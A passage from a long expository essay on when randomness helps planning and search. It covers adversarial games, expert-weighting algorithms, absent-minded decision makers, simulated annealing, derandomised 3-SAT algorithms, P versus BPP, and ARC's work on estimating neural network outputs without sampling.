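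The argument also assumes unlimited computation. The proof shows that a good fixed strategy exists without showing which one it is. An engineer could test all 1,024 fixed programs for ten coin tosses, but a hundred tosses would give about 10³⁰ programs. A reader of *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* pointed out that one might be able to prove that a range contains good choices even though every obvious choice in it is bad. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes in support, believed that every randomised method has a non-random rival that performs better "but requires more thought". A planner may not have time for that thought. Even the restaurant problem, in its general form, takes more computation than anyone has, except in small cases. Yudkowsky accepts limited computation as a second and very common exception.

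Finally, the planner must be able to tell its situations apart. Imagine a lockpicker who forgets everything after each try, including how many tries she has made. Every try looks the same to her, so any fixed rule makes her enter the same code each time, and she will almost certainly never open the lock. If she rolls dice for each code, she will open it after 160,000 tries on average, twice as many as someone with a list of codes would need. This doesn't contradict the averaging proof. Her dice rolls amount to a random choice among lists, and one of those lists would do better, but she can't follow a list because she can't remember her place in it. Icard rests his main case for randomness on limits of memory like hers.

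## Opponents, worst cases and forgetting

The averaging proof gives no reason to avoid randomness when an opponent studies the planner or when the planner forgets where it is. In either case, randomness can beat every fixed rule available to the planner. But this shows that the search itself benefits from randomness only if the randomness helps the planner find a plan. Randomness may instead be just a step in the plan, as when a careful calculation ends in the advice to roll a die.

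### Playing against a better guesser

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player with a fixed rule, however complicated, scores −1 in every round against an opponent who can predict her moves. If she instead gives each move a probability of one third, using dice the opponent can't see, she scores 0 on average. Only equal probabilities guarantee this average. If she plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who knows this will always play paper. The player then loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, for an average of −1/4.

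The averaging proof requires that a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Here each of the three fixed moves is worth −1, while an equal mixture of them is worth 0. The mixture does better because the opponent must respond without knowing which move will come up.

Yudkowsky thinks such cases are rare and describes the opponent in them as a superintelligence. In *The Power of Noise*, Jacob Steinhardt (2014) replies that the opponent only has to be better at the game than the player, and that such opponents are common. A player who notices that she keeps losing can stop the losses by using dice to choose her moves.

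As one commenter on *The Power of Noise* pointed out, the moves only have to be unpredictable to the opponent rather than truly random, so a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed is enough. But the generator's state must be hard to work out. In the first programming competition for the game, one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat its next move.

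The player's plan includes rolling dice, but she doesn't need randomness to find that plan. She can show with a little algebra that choosing each move with equal probability leaves the opponent with no profitable reply.

Randomness can also help when the other player isn't hostile. A reader of *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* described a game against an exact copy of oneself, in which the players can't communicate. Both win if they choose different options, and neither wins otherwise. Any fixed rule leads both to the same choice, so they never win, but they win half the time if each tosses a coin. Two copies of a program with the same random seed would also never win. Two copies with different serial numbers could win every time without randomness, for example by agreeing in advance that the lower number takes the first option.

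### Combining the advice of experts

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* is about a case in which randomness seems to improve predictions. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the algorithm in the title, which combines the advice of several "experts", usually other programs. In each round, every expert answers yes or no to a question, such as whether a photograph of a forest contains a camouflaged tank. All the experts start with a weight of 1. The algorithm adds up the weights for each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. It then receives the correct answer and halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

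Suppose there are n experts and the best of them makes m mistakes. The algorithm then makes at most

2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

mistakes. The proof follows the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, the experts who were wrong hold at least half the weight and lose half of what they hold, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, it is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best expert alone still has a weight of at least (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be less than that. Solving the inequality for M gives the limit.

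Now suppose that the algorithm picks its answer at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. If three quarters of the weight is behind "yes", it answers "yes" 75% of the time. The average number of mistakes is now at most

1.39m + 2 ln n.

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limit falls from 33 mistakes to an average of about 19. But the random version sometimes gives the answer to which it assigns a lower probability, like the people who guessed red when 70% of the cards were blue. In both cases, doing so provides no extra information.

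Yudkowsky argues that both limits describe the worst case. The algorithm makes as many mistakes as the first limit allows only if experts holding slightly more than half of the weight are wrong whenever it errs, and every expert is right whenever it is right. Only an opponent who knew all the weights could arrange this. The second limit allows for the same opponent but assumes that he can't foresee the random choices. If he gets the random numbers in advance, the second limit no longer holds, even though the algorithm gives the same answers. The second limit is therefore lower because the answers are kept secret from him, not because they are better.

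Yudkowsky and several readers also pointed out that a lower limit on mistakes doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer of them, since either algorithm may stay far below its limit. The random version does do better against an opponent, however. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the opponent always makes the algorithm's answer wrong. After 100 rounds, the original algorithm has made 100 mistakes, while the better expert has made at most 50. The random version would make no more than about 71 on average, provided the opponent has to settle each outcome before seeing its answer.

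Yudkowsky predicted that, without an opponent, the original should do better than the random version as long as some experts do better than guessing. A reader called Richard ran a few simulations with experts whose errors were independent, and the random version made more mistakes on average. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than their limits allow.

A planner could use this algorithm to evaluate candidate plans, for instance by predicting whether a route will be fast enough. The search would then include random answers, but they would help only if something arranged the traffic to make the predictions wrong.

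### Aaronson's string

In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Aaronson argued that randomness can help in the worst case even if it never helps on average. His first example was a string of n bits, of which either a third or two thirds are ones. A fixed method may have to look at 2n/3 + 1 bits to be certain which, while a small random sample gives the right answer with high probability. Another commenter, Don Geddis, objected that this compares certainty with near certainty.

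Aaronson then changed the example so that the random reader is certain too. Exactly n/4 of the bits are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half.

A string of 1,000 bits has 250 ones, all in the same half, and a reader must find out which half. If an opponent knows the order in which she will look, he can put zeros in the first 250 places she checks. The ones could still be in either half after those looks, because each half has room for 250 zeros and 250 ones. Every fixed order therefore needs at least 251 looks in the worst case, or n/4 + 1 for a string of n bits. A reader who stays in one half never needs more than that, because after 251 zeros that half no longer has room for the ones.

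A reader who picks positions at random has a 25% chance of finding a 1 on each look, however the opponent has arranged the string. (Aaronson first gave the chance as 50%, and one of his readers corrected him.) A single 1 is enough to answer the question, so she needs four looks on average, whether the string has a thousand bits or a billion. Her chance of still not knowing after 40 looks is about one in 100,000.

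If she can accept a small risk of error, she can look at random in the left half only and answer "right" if she never finds a one. If the ones are in the left half, each look has a one-in-two chance of missing them, so her risk of error halves with each look and is below one in a million after twenty.

Geddis still thought the comparison unfair, because it compared the worst case for the fixed reader with an average for the random one. Another commenter showed that a fixed order that alternates between the two halves does as well as random looks, averaged over all possible strings. The result depends on who arranges the string. In the table below, both readers alternate between the halves. One always starts on the left and reads each half from left to right, while the other tosses a coin to decide where to start and picks new positions in each half at random.

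| Who arranges the 1,000 bits | Looks needed with the fixed order | Looks needed with the random order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | About 3.5 on average | About 3.5 on average |
| An opponent who knows the method but not the random choices | Up to 501 | About 3.5 on average |
| An opponent who also knows the random choices | Up to 501 | Up to 501 |

The averaging proof covers only the case in which chance arranges the string. Aaronson cares about the case in which an opponent arranges it without seeing the random choices. He doesn't believe that inputs are really chosen by an enemy, but programmers seldom know what inputs a program will receive, and a method that works against such an opponent works without any assumptions about the inputs. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics, but he objected to calling this the "worst case", since the opponent can read everything about the program except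 its random bits. He also thought that if treating the inputs as random noise leads to trouble, they probably contain enough regularity to be worth exploiting.

Two other commenters, Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai, gave a reason to expect bad inputs even without an opponent. If a program is short, its worst input has a short description, namely "the worst input for this program". Inputs with short descriptions tend to turn up more often than others. For instance, some simple sorting programs are slowest on lists that are already in order, and people often give them such lists.

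Here randomness does help the search itself, saving many looks. But the search can succeed without it, because a reader who follows a fixed order and stays in one half always gets the right answer by the 251st look. Pseudorandom positions would also work as well as truly random ones, unless whoever arranged the string could predict them.

### Inputs nobody can foresee

*The Power of Noise* supports Aaronson's position and extends the argument beyond cases with an opponent. Steinhardt agrees that someone who has probabilities for everything never needs to randomise, but he argues that people often do better without such probabilities. One of his reasons comes from software design.

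Engineers build large programs from reusable components. Suppose a component works well only if 5% of its inputs are of one kind and 7% of another. Nobody can check this condition by looking at a single input, and any component that passes inputs to this one has to meet it too. A component that works for every input avoids the problem, and random choices are often an easy way to build one.

One commenter replied that a component that makes random choices also depends on an assumption about probabilities, namely that its random numbers really are random. Steinhardt answered that the component can generate those numbers itself, so programmers who use it have no extra condition to meet.

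Yudkowsky asked for a practical case, without an intelligent opponent, in which an ordinary pseudorandom generator would not be random enough. He argued that a bit has the same effect on a program wherever it came from. Another commenter answered that nobody knows of such a case, but that people still have to treat the numbers as truly random when they prove what a program can do. If so, Steinhardt's argument from software supports making choices unrelated to the inputs, and a deterministic program can do that.

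His other main example is the controlled trial. To find out whether a job training programme raises people's earnings, researchers can choose at random who takes part. If they instead let in the first people to apply, those people might earn more later just because they were keener to begin with. Researchers could allow for keenness, but Steinhardt argues that people run trials when they know too little to list everything that might matter.

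Several commenters replied that researchers could do better by making the groups alike on purpose, especially when the groups are small. Icard makes a similar point with the example of the four patients.

A commenter who defended randomisation invented an example of how a tidy rule can go wrong. Researchers testing whether liquorice makes people left-handed sort the residents of a windy town by address and send liquorice to every second one. Even and odd numbers are on opposite sides of the street, so all the liquorice goes to one side. Every screen door has its hinges on the west because of the wind, so people on that side open their doors with the left hand, and ten years later the liquorice group contains more left-handers. The commenter thought that few hidden links would survive such a rule in practice, but still preferred randomisation for large groups.

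Researchers can combine the two approaches by pairing people who are alike in known ways and tossing a coin within each pair. Some medical trials also combine randomness with earlier results. In a cancer trial called I-SPY 2, doctors measure biological markers in each new patient. A random draw then picks the patient's treatment, with odds that depend on those markers and the trial's results so far.

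In a trial, randomness helps with evaluating the options. Someone who wants to choose the best training programme needs to know how well each one works, and random assignment protects the comparison from unforeseen links between which programme people enter and how well they would have done anyway. A list of random numbers printed years ago would work just as well, provided that nobody could use it to steer particular people into a group.

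Steinhardt also describes a deal with a random outcome. A seller values an object at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000, but the buyer has only $500. They agree that the buyer will pay $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object. On average, the seller gives up $400 in value and receives $450, while the buyer pays $450 for $500 in value, so each gains $50. The averaging proof still holds for each of them. The buyer would rather pay $450 and be sure of the object, and the seller would rather take the $450 and keep it. But they have to agree on one arrangement, and neither would accept the other's favourite. They can work out the terms of this lottery without using randomness.

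### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can make randomness useful even when nobody else is involved. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

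A fixed rule has to tell him to do the same thing at both exits. If he always leaves the motorway, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Now suppose that he continues with probability p, with a new draw at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has a probability of p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with a probability of p². The plan is therefore worth

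4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives him an average payoff of 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which raises the average to 4/3. He then gets home on two trips in nine, reaches the motel on four and takes the disastrous exit on three.

He can't follow the better fixed plan that the averaging proof guarantees, just as the forgetful lockpicker can't follow her list. That plan is to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and it is worth 4. If he instead tosses a coin once in the bar and sticks to the result, he is choosing only between plans he can follow, so the proof applies in full and he can't get more than 1.

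Most kinds of forgetting don't have this effect. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to the mathematician John Isbell. As long as a person never faces two decisions in a row that look the same to him, some fixed rule is at least as good as any random one, even if he has forgotten other things he once knew. If he can face such decisions, a random rule is strictly better for some payoffs.

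The driver also needs a different kind of randomness from the rock-paper-scissors player, for whom a secret pseudorandom generator is enough. If the driver's generator restarted from the same seed at each exit, it would give the same answer both times. If it kept its place in the sequence, it would work as a memory, and he could use it to tell the exits apart and get home every time. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids. He needs something that can vary between the exits without revealing which one he has reached, such as a coin. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they remark that it is far from obvious that a decision maker has such a device.

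Much of the discussion since then has been about a different puzzle. Suppose the driver can't randomise and plans to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 2 (half of 4), which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He wants to change the plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't already expect when he was in the bar. The random plan has the same problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, any exit he reaches has a 3/5 probability of being the first, and by a similar calculation he should now continue with a probability of only 1/3.

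Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answer that the considerations differ between the bar and the road but that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other as given. Piccione and Rubinstein report that most of their critics arrive at the original plan of leaving with probability 1/3. One approach gives 5/9 instead. Even that plan is worth about 1.19, so the driver beats any fixed rule whichever side is right.

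The driver finds his plan in the bar by ordinary calculation. He uses randomness when he acts, to make up for the memory he lacks on the road.

### A robot that can't see the hole

A real robot can be in much the same position as the driver. In *On Probabilistic Strategies for Robot Tasks*, Erdmann (1989) had a robot arm put a rectangular aluminium peg into a hole that was less than a millimetre wider than the peg in one direction and a millimetre wider in the other. The robot took a picture from above and tried to find the edges of the peg and the hole. It moved the peg towards the hole if it could identify the edges reliably, and otherwise moved it randomly by up to about 2.5 millimetres. Then it took another picture and chose its next move using only that picture.

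The camera helped least when the peg was close to the hole, because it often couldn't see enough of the edges. If the robot had always made the same move there, the peg might have ended up in a place from which the camera guided it straight back to where it was. The robot would then have repeated the same steps forever, a loop that a random move could break.

The camera's position and the rough calibration also made some directions of approach better than others, though the robot had no information about which. From the best of four regions around the hole, it needed three movements on average. From the others it needed roughly fourteen, in about fifty trials. Erdmann explains the difference with a simple model. From a bad region, the robot makes two useless movements guided by the camera and then a random one, which is equally likely to take it to any of the four regions. On average it needs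 four such rounds, or 12 movements, to reach the good region and three more movements to finish, for a total of 15.

Erdmann also gives an abstract version of the problem. A system is in one of two states that the robot can't tell apart. Action A reaches the goal from the first state, and action B reaches it from the second. The wrong action leaves the system in one of the two states, unpredictably. For any fixed list of actions, the system might change in a way that makes every action wrong. If the robot tosses a coin before each action, it has an even chance of being right each time, so it reaches the goal in at most two steps on average. This holds however the system behaves, as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on the coin.

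The robot doesn't need the coin if it knows the probabilities. Suppose the wrong action leads to either state with probability one half. The robot can then repeat action A, which takes one step from the first state and three on average from the second. If both starting states are equally likely, this takes two steps on average, the same as with the coin.

A robot with a memory could also try different moves in a fixed order, but this isn't always easy. Erdmann considers a robot that has to mesh two gears and turns one slightly after each failed attempt. The smallest turn it can make may skip the right position, or each failed attempt may push the gear back to where it was. A robot that could predict these effects could avoid repeating the same failures without randomness, but its model of the gears may not be good enough.

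Erdmann wrote the peg program in advance, so the random movements are part of carrying out a plan. A planner can get into the same kind of loop while still searching if it scores plans too coarsely to distinguish neighbouring ones and keeps no record of those it has tried. Random steps would get it out of the loop, as would keeping a record if it has enough memory.

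## How much computing randomness saves

The averaging proof guarantees that a good fixed rule exists, but finding it can take longer than solving the planning problem itself. Generating random numbers takes almost no computation, and programs that search with them often work well. The strongest remaining argument for randomness is therefore that it helps a planner that is short of time. Testing that argument requires comparing how much computation a random method and the best deterministic method need on the same problem.

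### Leaving a local optimum

The courier who got stuck on the 31-minute route, five changes away from the 24-minute one, was using a search method called hill climbing. The name comes from picturing better plans as higher ground, so a local optimum is a hilltop with a higher hill somewhere else.

The simplest random remedy is to restart the search from a route chosen at random. Suppose hill climbing reaches the 24-minute route from 5% of the 4,096 possible starting routes. The courier then needs 20 starts on average and has a 95% chance of success within 59. If only one start in 4,000 led to that route, restarting would be hardly better than guessing routes at random.

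Simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues introduced in 1983, sometimes accepts a change for the worse instead. The program proposes a small random change. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a worse plan with probability

exp(−loss/temperature),

which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −loss/temperature. The loss is how much worse the new plan is, here in minutes, and the temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling makes metal less brittle.

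Suppose the five changes take the courier's route from 31 minutes to 33, 36, 34, 29 and finally 24. To reach the 24-minute route, the program has to accept a change that adds 2 minutes and then one that adds 3. To leave by the same path, it would first have to accept a change that adds 5.

| Loss | Chance of accepting it at temperature 6 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 72% | 14% |
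| 3 minutes | 61% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 43% | 0.7% |

If the program proposes the right changes, it accepts both losses 43% of the time at temperature 6 and 0.7% of the time at temperature 1. But at temperature 6 it also leaves the 24-minute route just as readily. The program therefore starts at a high temperature, so that it can pass through worse routes to reach better ones, and then lowers the temperature, so that it stays near a good route once it finds one.

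Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that the chance of ending at the best plan approaches certainty if the program cools slowly enough. If the courier's dead end, with its 5-minute climb out, is the deepest on the map, the temperature after t steps must not fall below 5/ln t. Cooling to half a minute then takes about 22,000 steps, enough to check all 4,096 routes five times. Practical programs cool much faster and lose this guarantee.

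Deterministic methods can accept losses too. Threshold accepting, which Gunter Dueck and Tobias Scheuer proposed in 1990, replaces the probability with a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4 minutes, the program would accept the losses of 2 and 3 minutes and refuse the loss of 5. The program usually still picks changes at random, but it can also try them in a fixed order.

Tabu search, which Fred Glover developed in the 1980s, keeps a list of recent changes so that it doesn't undo them. At each step it moves to the best neighbouring plan the list allows, even if that plan is worse than the current one. The courier would try all twelve changes and take the best, which gives 33 minutes. The best next change would return her to 31 minutes, but the list forbids it, so she takes the best of the others. If each step on the path above is the best one allowed, she reaches the 24-minute route after checking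 at most 60 routes. Her earlier rule of trying ever larger changes could have required checking 1,585.

On a different map, tabu search could lead her in a large circle once the early changes had dropped off the list. Some programmers prevent this by varying the length of the list at random. Neither tabu search nor simulated annealing has a useful guarantee for problems in general, and which is faster depends on the map. To compare them fairly, we need a problem for which people have proved how much work each kind of method takes.

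### Satisfying a formula

One such problem is 3-SAT. It has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three has its listed value. For the courier, a clause might read "left at fork 2, or right at fork 5, or left at fork 9". The task is to find an assignment, meaning a value for every variable, that satisfies all the clauses. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed how to write planning problems as logical formulas of this general kind, with variables that represent which action the planner takes at each moment.

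Checking one assignment is quick, but 50 variables have 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 10¹⁵. In the worst case, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables for every known method, random or not, though the rate differs between methods.

*A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Uwe Schöning, 1999) describes a simple random method. The program starts from a random assignment. If a clause fails, it picks one of that clause's three variables at random and switches its value, without checking whether the switch breaks other clauses. With n variables, it makes up to 3n switches before starting again from a new random assignment.

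We can see how well this works by fixing one assignment that satisfies the formula and counting the variables on which the program's current assignment differs from it. This count is the distance. In a failing clause, at least one of the three variables differs, because the fixed assignment satisfies that clause. Switching one of the three at random therefore shortens the distance with probability at least 1/3. A walk that moves one step closer with probability 1/3 and one step away with probability 2/3 has a 1/2 chance of ever getting one step closer than where it started, so its chance of ever reaching the fixed assignment from a distance of d is (1/2)ᵈ.

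The random start gets each variable right half the time. A right variable leaves the chance of success as it is, and a wrong one halves it, so each variable contributes a factor of

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

One start therefore succeeds with a probability of about (3/4)ⁿ, and the program needs about (4/3)ⁿ starts. For 50 variables that is about 1.8 million, against 10¹⁵ for trying everything. (Each start takes up to 150 switches, and the limit on switches costs a little more, but these factors grow far more slowly than (4/3)ⁿ.)

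If no assignment satisfies the formula, Schöning's program cannot prove it, though a deterministic method can. After 36 million failed starts, the chance that the program has missed a solution is only about two in a billion.

### Taking the chance out of Schöning's walk

Schöning's program chooses its starts and its switches at random. In 2002 Evgeny Dantsin and colleagues, Schöning among them, replaced both random choices. Their program starts from a fixed list of assignments, spread so evenly that every possible assignment is close to one on the list. It then takes a failing clause, tries all three switches in turn, and repeats the process after each one. If the solution is r switches away, it tries up to 3ʳ sequences of switches. The total is about 1.5ⁿ for n variables, or 640 million for 50, so randomness still seemed to save a great deal of computing at that point.

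Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder closed the gap in *A Full Derandomization of Schöning's k-SAT Algorithm* (2011). When many failing clauses have no variables in common, their program handles a batch of them together. Switching one variable in each of t clauses gives 3ᵗ combinations, but the program tries only a much shorter list, in which at least one combination is right for at least two thirds of the clauses. The sweep in steps of five saved tries on the combination lock in a similar way. When only a few separate failing clauses are left, the program tries all values of their variables. Every clause that still fails then has at most two variables to choose from.

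Each step towards the solution then multiplies the running time by only slightly more than 2, instead of by 3. The total running time is (4/3 + ε)ⁿ, where ε can be any positive number. A smaller ε requires a larger batch and more overhead.

Random and deterministic methods have both improved since. The best random ones are based on an algorithm by Ramamohan Paturi and three colleagues, which goes through the variables in random order and gives each a random value unless the clauses already force one. In 2019, Thomas Dueholm Hansen and three colleagues improved it so that its running time grows as about 1.307ⁿ. The running time of Sixue Liu's deterministic method of 2018 grows as about 1.328ⁿ.

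| Method | Random? | Growth | For 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | No | 2ⁿ | 10¹⁵ |
| Dantsin and colleagues | No | 1.5ⁿ | 640 million |
| Schöning | Yes | 1.333ⁿ | 1.8 million |
| Moser and Scheder | No | Just above 1.333ⁿ | Just above 1.8 million |
| Liu | No | 1.328ⁿ | 1.4 million |
| Hansen and colleagues | Yes | 1.307ⁿ | 650,000 |

The last column leaves out the slower-growing factors, so it compares growth rates, not running times. By this measure, randomness saves a factor of about two at 50 variables and nearly 3,000 at 500 variables, though at 500 even the random method needs about 10⁵⁸ steps. These figures are the best guarantees proved so far, and no one has shown that deterministic methods must be slower. Liu's deterministic method already beats the random one that Schöning published in 1999.

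Formulas that arise in practice are usually much easier to solve than the worst case. Programs that check computer chips solve formulas with very large numbers of variables, mostly by learning from contradictions. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the program finds the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. This takes little or no randomness. Algorithms related to Schöning's walk do well on randomly generated formulas, which have less structure to learn.

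### Working out the average at each step

Moser and Scheder had to tailor their replacement for randomness to one particular algorithm. The method of conditional expectations is more general and works whenever a program can calculate how well random choices would do on average.

Take a triangle and divide its three corners, A, B and C, into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If a coin decides each corner's group, each edge has a one in two chance of running between the groups, so the average is 1.5 edges. A deterministic program can place the corners one at a time, and before each placement it works out the average it would get if coins decided the rest:

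1. A goes into the first group. By symmetry, the average stays at 1.5.
2. If B joins A, their edge is lost and the other two each have an even chance, for an average of 1. If B goes into the second group, their edge counts and the average is 2. The program puts B in the second group.
3. Wherever C goes, exactly one of its two edges runs between the groups, so the total is 2.

No division of a triangle's points into two groups can cut more than two of its edges. On a larger network of points and edges, the method may miss the best division, but it always cuts at least half of the edges because, as in the averaging proof, at least one of the two possible placements for each point does at least as well as a coin toss would on average. The program calculates that average without tossing any coins.

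The same method applies to 3-SAT. A random assignment satisfies each clause with a probability of 7/8 (if its three variables are different), because only one of the eight combinations of values fails. A program that fixes one variable at a time by this method therefore always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. To satisfy all of them, it would have to check at each step whether any solution remained, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. The technique is an efficient replacement for randomness only where the averages can be calculated quickly.

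### P and BPP

Theorists study a general version of the question by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and BPP. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n⁵. BPP contains the problems that a program that can flip a fair coin can solve in polynomial time with at least a 2/3 probability of being right on every input. The allowance for error matters little, since running the program 101 times and taking the majority answer gives a wrong result less than once in a thousand. Every problem in P is also in BPP, because a program can ignore its coin. Nobody knows whether BPP contains any other problems.

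For some problems, researchers found a fast random method first and a fast deterministic one later. In the 1970s mathematicians found fast random tests for whether a number is prime, but for decades they had no deterministic test proven to always run in polynomial time. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002. Programmers still use the random tests, which are faster.

For some other problems, the fastest known methods still use randomness. One is deciding whether two long algebraic formulas are equal for all values of their variables, as (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y² are. Multiplying everything out can produce exponentially many terms. A random method substitutes random numbers for the variables and compares the results. If the formulas differ, the results will very probably differ within a few tries. No known deterministic method can decide whether the formulas are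 equal in polynomial time in all cases.

Most theorists nevertheless expect P and BPP to be equal, mainly because of a theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson (1997) in *P = BPP if E Requires Exponential Circuits*. Suppose a program tosses a million coins. If a pseudorandom generator could turn a 30-bit seed into a million bits that hardly changed the program's success rate, one could run the program on every seed, about a billion in total, and take the majority answer without using any randomness. The seed length grows slowly enough with the input size that the number of seeds stays polynomial.

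Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to build such a generator from any problem that can be solved in exponential time but needs exponentially large circuits, even when each input length can have its own circuit design. If such a problem exists, P equals BPP. Most theorists think one does, because otherwise specially designed circuits would save a lot of computation on every problem solvable in exponential time.

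Nobody has proved this, because nobody knows how to show that any such problem needs very large circuits. A direct proof faces the same difficulty, since Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that a fast deterministic test for whether two formulas are equal would imply limits on circuits that nobody has been able to prove. Theorists cannot even rule out the opposite extreme, in which random coin flips would let programs solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time.

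Even if P were proved equal to BPP, randomness could still save a planner time. The proof would mean that any yes-or-no problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it, but the deterministic program could be much slower. In the example, it runs a billion times as long as the random one, and a slowdown of this sort can still fit within polynomial time. The gap in Aaronson's string fits too, since n/4 + 1 looks is a polynomial number.

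### Estimating an average without trusting samples

Randomness also saves work in evaluating plans. To score a plan whose result depends on traffic, a program can simulate the plan on many random mornings and average the results. The expected squared error of that average is the variance of a single result divided by the number of mornings simulated, however complicated the simulation is.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, conjectures that knowledge of a neural network's structure can always be used to estimate the network's average output as well as random sampling does. Such an estimate could be of how often the network would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. It doesn't cover the search for plans, though a planner could use such an estimate as a score.

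ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take around 10¹⁸ random inputs to observe one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in all. This sample count is only an order of magnitude, because a million samples contain no example of a one-in-a-million event about 37% of the time. The saving also depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher. The three estimates still come from random samples, so knowing the structure reduces the random sampling needed but does not eliminate it.

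In a second example, the inputs have 100 bits but only the first ten affect the output, which is 1 for 49% of inputs. It takes about 10,000 random samples to tell 49% from 50%. A program written to vary only those ten bits can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact percentage.

Under the full principle, every network of any kind should have an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the network's own description. Given this explanation and about as much time as N runs of the network take, an estimator should have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the estimator has to answer questions picked at random from a large family.

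The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word for which ARC has no formal definition. As a rule of thumb, it may never assume that the cases it hasn't checked resemble those it has. ARC explained this in 2026 with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If a check of 1,000 numbers finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, the usual estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. It therefore divides the surplus of 40 by the full billion numbers, which gives about 0.00000004. That is much closer to the true average, because the two kinds of number are almost equally common.

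ARC adds that the thousand numbers may be selected at random. The principle restricts what an estimator may infer from the cases it checks, not whether it chooses them at random.

### Results so far

In 2025 ARC reported methods that match sampling on several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. This problem is close to planning. A program that could calculate the share exactly after fixing each variable could find a solution by always choosing the value that left the larger share, as in the triangle example. But an estimator that only matches sampling isn't accurate enough for this. If one assignment in 10¹⁵ is a solution, the estimator may need about as much time as drawing 10¹⁵ samples to tell that share from zero.

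In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks on any input. A multilayer perceptron is a simple kind of neural network in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The researchers' program describes the signals in each layer by their averages, spread and correlations, and calculates how the next layer changes this description. More accurate versions also track relations among three or four signals at a time.

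Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, the best version is n times faster than sampling if the network is wide enough and the permitted error is small enough. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions, while most of the experiments used units that replace negative totals with zero. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best version beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked four signals at a time did worse than sampling.

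The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With 5,695 samples, one can learn very little about an event much rarer than one in 5,695. Using about the same amount of arithmetic, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with a typical error of under 30%.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because it was not seriously optimized for speed. A larger limitation is that the networks had random weights. Training can make complicated relations among many signals important, and the method ignores most of them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which uses random samples.

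In earlier experiments on small language models, the best method also used random sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the task as estimating how often a model would rank a particular word first, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was allowed about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internal workings beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws random inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change.

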